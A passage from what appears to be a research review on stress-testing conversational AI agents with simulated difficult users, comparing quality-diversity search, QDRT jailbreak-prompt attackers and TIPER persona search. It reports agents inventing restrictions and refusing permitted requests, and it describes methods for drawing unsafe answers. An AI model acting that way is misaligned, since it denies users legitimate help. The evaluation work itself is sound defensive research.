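A comes out ahead on three of the five counts, but it would lead the developer to only two repairs. The taxonomy ranks the searches correctly here, but it understates the number of causes in both, and a different list of labels could have reversed the ranking. *CAFD* (2026) similarly points out that one set of tests for an image classifier or other neural network can reveal many failures but few underlying faults.

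How often each cause leads to a bad refund matters, as well as the number of causes. If customers often claim false approvals and rarely book near midnight, A's two repairs could prevent more bad refunds than B's five.

### An in-car assistant with conflicting counts

*Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (Negi, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) reports several of these counts for the same experiment. The researchers tested a car manufacturer's prototype assistant, which plans routes, finds places and controls vehicle settings, running it on six language models in turn.

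A language model played the driver. In the guided version, the driver could use five strategies: changing the subject and coming back to it, making ambiguous requests, piling up constraints, asking for something dangerous, and planning several stops on a tight schedule. Each strategy was meant to trigger one failure type that a judge model could assign. Once the judge assigned that type, the driver dropped the strategy for the rest of the conversation and tried the others. This method pursues variety within each conversation, but it is not a quality-diversity search because it has no archive.

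The unguided driver used the same language model, judge and opening requests as the guided driver, but no strategies. It also had one neutral persona instead of two personas, and a limit of eight turns instead of ten, so strategy was not the only difference between them. Each driver ran for six four-hour sessions per model.

A conversation counted as a failure if its success score fell below 0.75. The score is the average of four quality ratings and the share of the driver's requests that the assistant completed.

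| Measure | Guided driver | Unguided driver |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2,895 | 5,655 |
| Conversations that failed | 82.7% | 19.2% |
| Failing conversations without near-copies | 2,394 | 1,084 |
| Conversations with three or more failure types | 81.1% | 20.5% |
| Clusters reached | 96.9% | 99.0% |

The guided driver produced 2.21 times as many unique failing conversations, but this ratio is almost no evidence of variety. Removing near-copies eliminated none of the guided driver's failures, since its 2,394 unique failures match its 82.7% failure rate across 2,895 conversations. The ratio is 2.21 because the guided driver made the assistant fail about 4.3 times as often but completed about half as many conversations in the same time.

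Negi and colleagues also report that the guided driver triggered 2.96 times as many unique failure types per conversation as the unguided one. This average doesn't measure how many types each driver found overall, and both drivers triggered all six types for which the paper gives frequencies. Adding up those frequencies, a guided conversation contained about 3.4 of the six types on average and an unguided one about 1.1. The largest difference was in poor planning, which appeared in 62.3% of guided conversations and 0.6% of unguided ones. But 0.6% of the 5,655 unguided conversations is still about 34, enough for a developer to notice the problem. The guided driver also had an advantage in the number of types per conversation because it changed strategy whenever it had triggered a failure type.

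To measure cluster coverage, Negi and colleagues pooled both drivers' failures for each model, using a method from *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026). The best number of clusters averaged between 2.2 and 4.4, depending on the model. The unguided driver had at least 94 failures per model and the guided one at least 234, so it would have been surprising if either had missed a cluster. The clusters were poorly separated, with silhouette scores from 0.08 to 0.25, where scores near 1 indicate distinct clusters and scores near 0 indicate overlapping ones. Negi and colleagues conclude that the failures were fairly homogeneous. The embeddings may instead have mostly captured what the driver was asking for and missed differences in the assistant's mistakes.

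All these results are therefore compatible. The guided driver caused failures more often and produced more types of failure per conversation, but it found no groups of failures that the unguided driver had missed. The number of causes behind these failures remains unknown. In one example, the assistant keeps proposing the same motorway route whatever the driver asks. Negi and colleagues describe this as three types of failure (violating a constraint, forgetting the context and omitting a request), but a single repair might fix all three.

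The failure types are also less certain than the failure rates. Twelve people rated 37 conversations, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. But they rated whole conversations and completed requests, not the turn-by-turn labels behind the figure of 2.96. Some of those labels look doubtful. The strategy of asking for something dangerous most often led to the label for an unjustified refusal, even though refusing may have been right.

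### Counting by repair

Software testers have a similar problem with fuzzers, programs that feed another program large numbers of altered inputs to make it crash. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) examines 57,142 inputs that crashed a small programming utility. A common method had counted all of them as unique. Developers had since fixed most of the bugs, so the study could run every input on 812 later versions and find the change that stopped each crash. Two crashes had the same cause if the same narrow fix stopped both. Nine fixes stopped the crashes from all but about 100 of the inputs.

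Counting crashes also gave a misleading comparison of two fuzzers. One produced far more crashes than the other (*p* = 10⁻¹⁰) but found only slightly more bugs, a difference that could have been chance (*p* = 0.066). Grouping crashes by the last three function calls worked better but still produced 595 groups for the nine bugs. About 16% of these groups mixed crashes from different bugs. One bug had caused only two crashes, both in mixed groups, so a tester who kept one crash per group could have missed it.

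A developer could apply the same idea to simulated users:

1. Test every difficult user again on the unchanged agent to get a fresh failure rate.
2. Choose one failure and make the narrowest change that should prevent it. For the false approval, this might be an instruction to accept an approval only if the booking record contains it.
3. Test every user on the changed agent. Those who no longer cause failures probably exposed the same weakness.
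4. Check that the agent still completes its ordinary tasks. An agent that refuses everyone also gives no forbidden refunds.
5. Keep the change, choose a user who still causes failures and repeat.

The number of repairs is then an estimate of the number of distinct weaknesses. It is inexact partly because an agent can pass by chance. If a user makes the agent fail 25% of the time, the agent has a 10% chance (0.75⁸) of passing eight rollouts in a row without any repair, so about four of 40 such users would seem to be fixed. A conversation can also have more than one fault. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a second, independent fault contributed to 34 of the 95 failures, so repairing either fault alone might not have prevented those 34.

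It can also be hard to find a repair that works. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) labelled agents' failures by cause in tasks such as answering questions and editing spreadsheets, then tried different repairs. In 59.7% of comparisons, no single repair led to success. For execution errors, the best repair that kept the same model was to improve the software around it, so that the agent received error messages and could try again. For failures to follow a procedure, written instructions did not clearly help more than other repairs. This matters for the refund agent, which mainly fails by not following its policy. Switching to a stronger model fixed the most failures of every type, but a developer who counted that as one repair would wrongly treat many different weaknesses as the same one.

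Approximate fixes may be enough to count distinct weaknesses. *Semantic Crash Bucketing* (van Tonder, Kotheimer and Le Goues, 2018) used templates to generate approximate fixes for crashes, and grouping the crashes by these fixes worked about as well as grouping them by the real ones. For an agent, the approximate fix could be an extra check before a tool call, even one the developer would never ship.

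A developer can test a suspected cause before attempting a repair. *DoVer* (2025) edits the step that seems to have gone wrong and replays the run from there. This tests the explanation of one failure, but not whether another failure has the same cause. Huang, Ma and colleagues wrote new tasks that kept the suspected trigger and changed the setting. For 48 of the 119 explanations they tested (40.3%), the same error did not recur in any of at least three new tasks. For only 20 did it recur in at least two-thirds of the new tasks. A plausible explanation of one failure is therefore weak evidence of a general fault, though some errors may not have recurred because the new tasks left out part of the trigger.

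A developer can also plant known defects in the agent and count how many a search detects. The developer then knows the number of causes in advance, but planted defects may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

Repair-based counting need not cost much in model fees. Testing 48 elites with eight rollouts each, once before any repair and once with each of five repairs, would take 48 × 8 × 6 = 2,304 conversations. At the 11 cents per conversation implied by Xie and colleagues' figures, that would cost about $250, plus the cost of the checks on ordinary tasks. Writing the repairs takes most of the effort, which is why automatic labels and clusters are attractive substitutes.

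### Do automatic labels match human diagnoses?

People often disagree about why an agent failed. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people labelled errors in agents' work on reasoning problems. They agreed on 86.8% of decisions, but most labels don't apply to most failures, so much of this agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by scoring chance agreement as 0 and perfect agreement as 1. The kappa between the two people was 0.47, and the kappa between a language model and each person averaged 0.54. In *BenchTrace* (2026), two language models labelled the same failures, with kappas between 0.23 and 0.64 across tasks. Agreement was lowest for the tasks with the most complicated lists of labels.

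Clearer categories may make labels more consistent. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports initial kappas of about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because the boundaries between categories were ambiguous. A person and a language model reached kappas of 0.72 to 0.81 for the names of the failures in the full dataset. But even perfect agreement would not show that each label corresponds to a separate repair.

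Huang, Ma and colleagues asked two people to check descriptions of 30 failures. On average, they accepted 90.0% of the descriptions that the system had assigned and rejected 83.3% of similar descriptions from other groups, so the descriptions were mostly accurate and fairly specific. However, a person can agree that two descriptions are different without knowing whether one repair would fix both failures.

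Experiments are more informative when the faults are already known. *Improving Test Distance for Failure Clustering with Hypergraph Modelling* (2021) grouped failed tests of ordinary software with known faults. In 69% of the programs with several faults, its method found the right number of faults and put every failure in the right group. Grouping failures is easier in ordinary software because a tester can see which lines of code each test ran.

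In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether clusters of errors represent separate faults in small neural networks that classify images, text and Android apps or predict steering angles. They retrained a network on most of the errors in one cluster, then tested it on the remaining errors in that cluster and on errors in other clusters. Across the four datasets, this corrected an average of 67% to 87% of the remaining errors in the same cluster and 16% to 32% of those in other clusters. They conclude that each cluster represents a separate fault. The clusters clearly captured something about the causes, but retraining on one also fixed some errors in others, so counting clusters would probably overstate the number of repairs needed.

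## Does coverage find more distinct weaknesses than searching for the single hardest user?

The agent being tested partly determines whether quality-diversity search or a single-objective adversary finds more distinct weaknesses for the same money, because one serious fault calls for a different search than ten small ones.

### The arguments for and against coverage

The main argument for coverage is that it prevents the search from finding the same weakness repeatedly, because the archive also keeps simulated users who are less difficult than the hardest one. Modifying these easier users may also lead to very difficult ones.

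With coverage, the developer also learns where the agent rarely fails. If the agent never fails in 160 typical conversations with angry travellers, its true failure rate with them is probably below 2%. After *n* trials without a failure, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/*n*. An adversary that stopped testing angry travellers after a few attempts would leave the failure rate much less certain.

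The main argument against coverage is that most of the budget may go to cells where the agent has no faults. The 48-cell search described earlier tries 20 personas per cell, using 7,680 conversations in total. Suppose the agent has no faults in 42 cells, and each of the other six hides a fault that only one persona in a hundred triggers. The search has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99^20) of triggering the fault in any given one of those six cells. Using the whole budget on those six would allow 160 personas per cell and raise that chance to 80%.

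No search starts with a list of the six cells to test. A single-objective adversary would probably converge on the first fault it found and miss the other five, even though it shifts its budget toward users who cause failures.

Rainbow teaming favors cells with low fitness, which would make the waste worse in this example because a cell can also have low fitness when the agent has no fault there. Once the six faulty cells reached a fitness of 0.5, only about one new persona in a thousand would go to them under that paper's settings.

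### Attackers trained to fill a grid

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compares its method, QDRT, with a single-objective adversary. QDRT trains small language models to write prompts that draw unsafe answers from a target model. As in rainbow teaming, each attack is a single message rather than a conversation. The grid has 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 kinds of harm and 11 styles of attack.

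QDRT's attackers are behavior-conditioned, which means that each attempt begins with an instruction to aim for one cell, such as a privacy violation through role play. If the attacker writes prompt *x* for harm *c* and style *s*, its reward is an average over the target's possible answers *y*:

reward = average of *P(c | x, y)* · *P(s | x)* · *r(x, y)*

Here *r* is the probability that the answer is unsafe, according to the classifier Llama Guard. *P(c | x, y)* is the probability that the answer falls under the requested harm, and *P(s | x)* is the probability that the prompt has the requested style, both according to judge models. A prompt with an *r* of 0.9 scores only about 0.14 if the harm matches with probability 0.8 and the style with probability 0.2. An attacker therefore can't score well by using the same style in every cell, at least if the judge recognizes the style.

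QDRT divides the grid among four attackers by style. Every 400 training steps, it reassigns the styles so that each attacker gets some it already produces often. An archive stores the most harmful prompts for each cell, and about half of the training steps reuse prompts from it.

Wang and colleagues compared QDRT with two ways of training a single attacker. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, rewards unsafe answers and penalizes only drift from the starting model, so it produces a single-objective adversary. GFlowNet trains the attacker to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, which should preserve some variety among prompts that work equally well. All the trained attackers had the same number of evaluations, and their results are averaged over five runs. Each table entry gives archive coverage, followed by the QD-score out of 154.

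| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker before reward training | 60%, 52.2 | 69%, 51.9 | 73%, 80.0 |
| Attacker before reward training, told which cell to aim for | 75%, 64.0 | 83%, 66.3 | 82%, 101.1 |
| REINFORCE | 58%, 64.2 | 58%, 63.9 | 68%, 81.2 |
| GFlowNet | 74%, 80.2 | 75%, 77.0 | 80%, 101.3 |
| QDRT | 96%, 102.2 | 98%, 93.9 | 98%, 130.2 |
| Rainbow teaming | 40%, 32.1 | 66%, 53.2 | 46%, 60.0 |

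REINFORCE training lowered coverage on all three targets but raised the QD-score. The drop in coverage was tiny for Llama and 11 percentage points for Gemma. We would expect this pattern from the repetition argument.

Much of QDRT's advantage seems to come from telling the attacker which cell to target. Attackers that had only learned from examples to target a given cell, with no reward training, covered 75% to 83% of the grid, slightly more than GFlowNet training achieved.

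The results offer less support for stepping stones. REINFORCE's prompts had an average strength (QD-score per filled cell) of about 0.72 on both Llama and Gemma, while QDRT's averaged 0.69 on Llama and 0.62 on Gemma. QDRT's higher totals on those targets therefore come entirely from filling more cells. Its prompts were stronger on average only against Qwen (0.86, compared with 0.78 for REINFORCE). However, these averages may understate QDRT's strength, because the cells that only QDRT filled may be harder to attack.

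The comparison also favors QDRT because QDRT optimizes coverage and QD-score on this grid, while REINFORCE and GFlowNet training had no information about the grid. When Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the styles, QDRT still had the highest QD-score on every target, so its lead did not depend on one style judge. But Llama Guard supplied both the reward and the final harm scores. Coverage and QD-score also don't measure how many distinct weaknesses a target has. A single weakness, such as answering any request framed as fiction, could fill many of the 154 cells.

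Rainbow teaming covered less of the grid than REINFORCE on two of the three targets, so searching for variety doesn't guarantee finding more variety. This may be partly because rainbow teaming started from weaker prompts than the trained attackers did. Wang and colleagues also sorted rainbow teaming's prompts by measured descriptors, so a prompt that missed its assigned cell did not count toward that cell.

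### Unique failures in parking and driving

A fairer comparison would count something that neither search optimizes. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) come closer to this in *The Pursuit of Diversity* with INDAGO-Nexus, which looks for situations where a trained control program fails. They tested three such programs, none of which converses. The programs park a car, drive a car along a track and make a simulated humanoid walk. In the parking task, a test scenario specifies the target space, the car's starting position and heading, and which of the 20 spaces are occupied.

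INDAGO, the predecessor of INDAGO-Nexus, has one objective: to find scenarios likely to make the program fail. A small neural network predicts how likely each scenario is to cause a failure, and a genetic algorithm looks for the scenarios with the highest predictions. INDAGO-Nexus adds a second objective, distance from the scenarios it has already selected. It tests the same idea as quality-diversity search, that a search should pursue variety as well as failure, but it is not a search of the MAP-Elites kind because it has no cells.

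Bartlett and colleagues counted unique failures by grouping failed runs into clusters, with each cluster counting as one failure. They compared runs by the path followed for the two cars and by vertical movement for the humanoid. They increased the number of clusters only when this improved the separation between them by at least 20%, so that small differences would not inflate the count. The clusters describe how the program behaved, whereas INDAGO-Nexus optimizes differences between scenarios, so INDAGO-Nexus's advantage is less circular than QDRT's.

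Over 50 runs, INDAGO-Nexus found a median of 7 unique failures in parking, 40% more than INDAGO's 5. In driving, its median was 5.5, 83% more than INDAGO's 3. Both methods found only one unique failure with the humanoid.

The total number of failures gives a different ranking. In parking, INDAGO caused a median of 14.5 failures, compared with 10 for INDAGO-Nexus. In at least half of INDAGO's parking runs, all the failing scenarios fell into a single cluster of similar settings. INDAGO's single-objective search therefore made the car fail more often but in fewer different ways, as the argument for coverage predicts.

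The advantage depended on how INDAGO-Nexus chose its final tests. Each search produces a set of scenarios that trade off predicted failure against novelty, and one of them becomes a test. In parking, choosing the scenario with the best balance gave a median of about 7 unique failures, while choosing the one with the highest predicted failure gave only 3 or 4, fewer than INDAGO. In driving, choosing the highest predicted failure did slightly better than choosing the best balance. Adding a diversity objective may thus achieve little in some tasks if the final selection ignores it.

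Different clusters of paths may also share a cause, since one fault may make cars crash along different paths if they start in different places. The number of unique driving failures varied greatly between runs. For INDAGO-Nexus, the interquartile range was 6, which was larger than the median.

### How TIPER searches for a hard persona

TIPER, the search introduced earlier by Xie and colleagues, does test conversational agents. Its goal is a single persona that lowers the agent's average success rate across many tasks as far as possible. In the main experiments it runs for 15 rounds. Each round works as follows:

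1. Pick a persona from a small active set and run it on ten tasks, twice each.
2. From the conversations, have a language model suggest three weaknesses, choose one and rewrite part of the persona (usually about half) to exploit it. This is the reflection-guided mutation.
3. Apply the two text filters described earlier, one for unclear or task-specific personas and one for near-copies.
4. Run the new persona on the same ten tasks, and continue only if the agent does worse than it did with the parent.
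5. Run it on a separate set of 20 or 30 ranking tasks, and reject it if it exceeds the 5% limit on severe user errors. This is the integrity gate.
6. Decide whether the new persona joins the active set.

If a proposal fails a check, the language model gets the reason and tries again, for up to eight attempts in total. The model's instructions also discourage stalling. Conversations that reach the step limit do not count as failures, so the persona has to lead the agent to a wrong action rather than just waste time.

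In the last step, TIPER uses task-wise Pareto selection to drop dominated personas. One persona dominates another if the agent does at least as badly with it on every ranking task and worse on at least one. The table shows an invented case with three travellers and three tasks. Each number is the agent's success rate over two conversations.

| Persona | Refund | Seat change | Lost bag | Average |
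|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims an earlier approval | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Reveals one detail at a time | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Pleads a family emergency | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The traveller who pleads an emergency leaves the active set because the traveller who claims an approval is at least as hard on every task. The traveller who reveals one detail at a time is no harder on average, but she stays because she is the hardest on the seat change. Task-wise selection works somewhat like an archive whose cells are tasks. It keeps users who cause failures on different tasks, and the developer does not have to choose any user features.

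Average difficulty may influence selection more than this example suggests. With 30 tasks, one persona is rarely at least as hard as another on every task, so few personas drop out. TIPER keeps only three and, if more qualify, chooses those with the lowest average success rates. After the last round, it tests only the persona with the lowest average.

### How much harder TIPER's personas are

As the agent, GPT-5.4 succeeded less often with TIPER's persona than with the default user in all 12 settings, which ranged from customer service to maths and coding. The drop was between 5.8 percentage points (banking) and 33.7 points (maths), with a median of 16.1. In telecom, the average success rate fell from 81.5% to 56.2%, and the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts fell from 70.4% to 35.2%.

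Some of these drops could be due to chance, because each test set had only 40 to 57 tasks. The 95% confidence intervals include zero in three of the four customer-service domains (banking, retail and airline). For retail, the interval runs from an improvement of 5.6 points to a drop of 19.8. The evidence is much stronger in telecom, maths and food delivery.

Xie and colleagues also ran a separate search for each of seven agents in each of four domains. All 28 searches found a persona that lowered the agent's average score, by a median of 22.9 points, though eight of the confidence intervals include zero. How hard a user is depends on both the agent and the domain. The drop was largest for Qwen3.7-Plus in telecom (39.5 points) and smallest for GLM-5.2 in maths (0.8 points), but GLM-5.2 lost 25.3 points in telecom.

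The integrity gate forbids some ways of causing failure, yet it made the search more effective. In telecom, GPT-5.4 dropped 25.3 points with the full method, 10.5 without the gate and 4.3 without the check on persona texts. Xie and colleagues suggest that the checks steer the search away from shortcuts that work only on the tasks it has seen. Repetition could also explain the smaller drop without the text check, if removing that check also removed the filter for near-copies, but they did not test the two filters separately.

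The size of the effect depends heavily on the model that plays the user. The telecom drop shrank to under 5 points with other simulators. In delivery, the drop was 25.0 points with the original simulator, 12.5 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 5.8 with Claude Sonnet 5. The agent was still less consistent with every simulator. The share of delivery tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 20.0 points with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 17.5 with Claude Sonnet 5, nearly as much as the original 22.5. TIPER's hardest user is therefore a combination of a text and a simulator, and real customers who behaved as the text describes might be much easier or harder for the agent.

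### The comparison with PPol

The comparison between TIPER and PPol doesn't test difficulty against coverage, because both methods search for difficult users and neither is rewarded for covering more kinds of behavior. The original PPol evolves a program that writes personas, and rewards users who span the range of human behavior. Xie and colleagues' variant still evolves such a program, but rewards it for making the agent fail.

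The variant had the same number of search conversations as TIPER and up to 100 steps of evolution. Its final program then wrote a new persona for each test task, whereas TIPER chose one persona on the ranking tasks and used it for every test task. Xie and colleagues also tested four fixed, hand-written difficult users. The table shows, in percentage points, how each changed the average score of an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

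| Domain | Hardest hand-written user | PPol variant | TIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | −10.2 | +4.3 | −13.0 |
| Airline | 0.0 | +1.0 | −6.7 |
| Retail | −1.2 | +0.6 | −9.9 |
| Delivery | −7.5 | −13.3 | −21.6 |

TIPER caused the largest drop in all four domains, and did so again with GPT-5.4 as the agent. The PPol variant made the DeepSeek agent do slightly better than usual in three domains. The hand-written users sometimes had nearly as large an effect as TIPER. In the airline domain, an emotional user lowered GPT-5.4's score by 9.0 points, only one point less than TIPER's persona did. However, 10% of the failed conversations with the emotional user contained an error that could have made the task impossible, and none of TIPER's did.

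The results suggest that revising one persona in detail is a better way to find a hard user than evolving a program that writes many personas. This conclusion is tentative because writing a new persona for every task is harder than refining one text and reusing it. Xie and colleagues say that the comparison is not a matched benchmark of the algorithms.

### One behavior, many failures

A hard persona may also reveal more than one weakness, because the agent is tested with it on many different tasks. Xie and colleagues examined 139 pairs of conversations in which GPT-5.4 completed a task with the default user but failed it with a TIPER persona. Two judges independently labelled what the user did and what the agent got wrong, and the researchers kept only the labels both judges agreed on.

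In one retail example, a customer wanted to swap a laptop for another model, send that order to her New York address and change a watch in a second order. The agent completed all three requests when the default user presented them early, but TIPER's customer revealed them separately. The policy lets the agent modify the items in an order only once. The agent wrongly extended this rule to the address change and refused a combination that the policy allows. The task was solvable, because the customer had supplied every detail and confirmed the agent's summary before the error.

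The list of agent mistakes has six named types:

- trusting what the user says about a device without checking it
- completing one part of a request and leaving the rest undone
- inventing a restriction that doesn't exist
- abandoning a conditional request instead of checking the condition
- assuming that a tool is unavailable
- choosing an option before looking at all of them

The links between user behavior and agent mistakes are many-to-many. Users who revealed their requests bit by bit often led the agent to overlook options or assume it lacked a tool. Users who gave few details, or did not correct a wrong assumption, often led the agent to trust unverified reports. Vague references, bundled requests and requests to go one step at a time each led to several kinds of mistake.

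This pattern complicates the argument for coverage. If one behavior can trigger several mistakes, testing a single difficult user on many tasks may reveal more weaknesses than the repetition argument suggests. If several behaviors trigger the same mistake, an archive sorted by behavior will contain some of the repetition it was meant to prevent. Xie and colleagues' data can't show how many mistakes each persona exposed, because they combine results from eight domains that were searched separately. The six types are also labels, and each may not correspond to a separate repair.

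TIPER doesn't settle whether coverage finds more distinct weaknesses than searching for the single hardest user. Xie and colleagues measured average harm and did not count causes, so a 25-point drop could come from one common fault or from ten rare ones. TIPER also doesn't search only for the most harmful persona, since its active set favors personas that cause failures on different tasks. They didn't test a version without this selection, so its contribution is unknown. Up to three personas were left at the end, but they tested only one. Running the other two on the 54 telecom test tasks, three times each, would have taken only 324 more conversations and could have shown whether they exposed different faults.

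### Testing suspected weaknesses one by one

A tester can also target the causes of failure directly, without an archive or a search for the hardest user. Komoravolu and Mrini (2026), in *Agent-Testing Agent*, describe a program that reads an agent's code, questions the agent's developer and searches the web for problems in similar systems. It uses this information to list suspected weaknesses, then tests each one in three conversations with different personas. It makes the conversations harder when the agent does well and easier when it does badly.

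Komoravolu and Mrini compared the program with ten professional annotators on two agents, one that plans trips and one that writes Wikipedia-style articles. Each annotator invented three personas per agent and talked to the agent as each of them. The researchers then grouped the annotators' complaints into categories and matched them with the program's.

| Categories | Trip planner | Article writer |
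|---|---|---|
| Reported by the annotators | 5 | 7 |
| Tested by the program | 8 | 10 |
| On both lists | 3 | 6 |

At three conversations per category, the program needed about as many conversations as the annotators, who used 30 per agent. It finished in 20 to 30 minutes, while the annotators' round took ten days, including scheduling. Komoravolu and Mrini conclude that the program finds more diverse and more severe failures than experts do.

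The counts support this only weakly, because the annotators' categories are complaints, while the program's are topics it tested. The program scored the agent from 1 to 10 in each category, where higher is better. The agent scored above 8 in four of the five trip-planning categories that only the program covered, so it apparently handled those four well. The clearest weakness that no annotator had reported was the article writer's handling of contradictory instructions, which scored 3.5.

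The annotators also found problems that the program missed. Five of the ten complained about the trip planner's tone and three about the article writer's, but tone was not on either of the program's lists. The main limitation of planned testing is that the program checks only for weaknesses on its list. A search that rewards failure can find a weakness nobody suspected, provided its scoring rule detects the failure.

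The scores may be unreliable. When Komoravolu and Mrini removed code analysis and web search from their testing system, the article-writing agent's score for remembering context rose from 4.3 to 8.5, although the agent hadn't changed. The weaker testing system probably wrote easier tests, but with only three conversations per category, chance could also explain part of the rise.

### What a fair comparison would look like

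None of these studies compares how many distinct weaknesses a quality-diversity search and a single-objective search over simulated users find with the same budget. Rainbow teaming's comparison with PAIR used single prompts, and the in-car study compared two scripted drivers. But the experiment is feasible because its main components already exist.

It would need one agent, one simulator, one set of tasks and the same starting personas throughout. Four searches would then run with equal numbers of conversations:

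- MAP-Elites with 48 cells and measured descriptors
- the same algorithm with one pool of 48 users, in which each new user competes with the weakest member of the whole pool
- a single-objective search that restarts from scratch several times
- a language model that writes personas for each cell, with no selection or mutation

MAP-Elites and the search with one pool differ only in which users compete, so any difference in their results would come from the cells. The language model without selection is worth including because QDRT's attackers covered most of their grid before any reward training. If the language model alone found as many weaknesses as MAP-Elites, evolution would add nothing beyond asking for variety.

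The restarts matter because a single-objective adversary that repeats itself within a run may still find different faults in different runs. Suppose an agent has five weaknesses, and a run settles on each of them with probability 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. One run finds one weakness. Ten shorter runs would find about 3.3 on average:

expected number = Σ (1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^10) ≈ 1.00 + 0.89 + 0.65 + 0.46 + 0.34 ≈ 3.3

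An archive that found three weaknesses would look much better than one long search for the hardest user and slightly worse than ten short searches. Ten short searches are a viable option only if each is long enough to find a difficult user, so the experimenters would have to try several lengths.

The budget should count every conversation a search uses, including those that lacked task integrity and those that repeated earlier tests. Each search should also be allowed to submit any user it tested. Otherwise the single-objective search would lose credit for weaknesses it found early and then discarded, even though a developer could recover them from its logs.

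The experimenters would then retest the submitted users on new tasks and pool the remaining failures. Engineers who don't know which search found each failure would repair the agent one fault at a time, as described in the previous section. A search would get credit for a weakness if repairing it stops at least one of that search's users from causing failures. Planting a few known faults beforehand would also show what every search missed, which the repairs can't.

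Plotting the number of weaknesses found against the number of conversations would be more useful than comparing only the final totals. A single-objective search exploits the first fault it finds, so it may well be ahead after 500 conversations and behind after 5,000. The experimenters should also report how often each weakness affects ordinary customers, so that a search doesn't win by collecting trivial faults.

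If the number of weaknesses found varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1, each search would need about 16 runs to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting an average difference of one weakness. At 7,680 conversations per run, the four searches would need 491,520 conversations, or about $54,000 at the 11 cents per conversation estimated earlier. Detecting a difference of two weaknesses would take about a quarter as many runs.

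A further comparison, closer to how developers work, would test an archive against a cycle of search and repair. A single-objective adversary finds the agent's worst fault, an engineer repairs it, and the adversary searches again. Each repair stops the adversary from repeating the same trick. The cycle takes longer because the engineer works between searches, and a careless repair may hide a fault without removing it. But if the cycle found as many weaknesses as an archive for the same number of conversations, developers who planned to repair the agent anyway would have little reason to choose descriptors.

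## How does the choice of descriptors decide which failures are found?

A developer who uses an archive has to choose its descriptors before knowing what is wrong with the agent. Software testers face a similar choice in partition testing, where they divide a program's possible inputs into groups and test a few from each, instead of drawing inputs at random. The groups work like the cells of an archive, and simple probability shows when they help.

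### When do cells help?

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, compared how well partition testing and random testing detect faults. Suppose a developer could simulate a very large number of travellers, and a share *θ* of them would make the agent fail. To keep the example simple, each traveller causes a failure either always or never. If the developer tests *n* travellers at random, the probability of seeing at least one failure is:

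P(random) = 1 − (1 − *θ*)^*n*

Alternatively, the developer can sort the travellers into cells and test *nᵢ* of them from cell *i*, where a share *θᵢ* cause failures. The probability is then:

P(by cell) = 1 − Π (1 − *θᵢ*)^*nᵢ*, multiplied over all cells

The table compares the two methods for ten tests when 10% of all travellers cause failures.

| Where the failures are | Tests per cell | Random | By cell |
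|---|---|---|---|
| Filling one of ten equal cells | 1 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Spread evenly over ten equal cells | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| All in the larger of two cells, which holds 90% of travellers | 5 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

In the first row, one cell contains only travellers who cause failures, so a single test there is enough to find a failure. In the second row, the descriptor is unrelated to the failures, so dividing travellers into cells neither helps nor hurts. For the third row, suppose the descriptor is anger, 10% of travellers are angry, and the agent fails only with some of the calm ones. The developer runs half the tests on angry travellers, who never cause a failure. About 11% of the calm travellers do (0.10/0.90), so the other five tests have only a 0.45 chance of including one of them.

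*Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) reviews what has been proved with these formulas. Weyuker and Jeng found that testing by cell is at least as good as random testing if all cells have the same size and get the same number of tests. More generally, this holds if each cell gets tests in proportion to its size. No other allocation guarantees this for every program, wherever its failures lie. In the example with anger, nine tests on calm travellers and one on an angry traveller would raise the probability of finding a failure from 0.45 to 0.654, just above the 0.651 of random testing.

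MAP-Elites picks parents from all filled cells equally often, so a rare kind of user gets far more tests than its share of the population would give it. This assumes that rare users cause more than their share of failures. When they do, the search can be much more likely to find a failure. Suppose that 10% of travellers are angry, and that half of the angry travellers and none of the others cause failures. Ten tests split equally between angry and other travellers then find a failure with a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.50 for proportional testing and 0.40 for random testing.

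A developer rarely knows in advance which of these situations applies. Gutjahr (1999) therefore treated the failure rates as uncertain and found that partition testing compares better with random testing than earlier work had suggested. For example, suppose each of the two cells, whatever its size, has a 10% chance of containing only failures and otherwise contains none. Testing both cells finds a failure with probability 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. Ten random tests will almost certainly include a calm traveller, but 35% of the time they include no angry traveller, which lowers the probability of finding a failure to about 0.16.

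The benefit of dividing the search space into cells depends mainly on whether the failures are concentrated in some of them. Chen and colleagues describe early simulations in which partition testing was only marginally better than random testing. In a later experiment on published programs with planted errors, testers divided the inputs into equal groups without any theory of where the errors were. This improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average, ranging from no significant difference to 27%. Descriptors chosen only for variety may help about as little.

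These formulas give the chance of finding at least one failure, but a developer wants to find as many distinct weaknesses as possible. Cells can be more useful for that. Suppose the agent has three faults, and each affects everyone in one of the ten equal cells and nobody else. One test per cell finds all three faults, while ten random tests find about two on average (3 × 0.65). The best descriptors would give each cause of failure its own cell.

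Partition testing is only partly comparable to searching with an archive. MAP-Elites improves the users it has already found, which partition testing doesn't do, and it can't sample a particular kind of user, such as an angry traveller, on request. The formulas describe what the cells contribute before mutation and selection have any effect.

### Four ways an archive can hide a weakness

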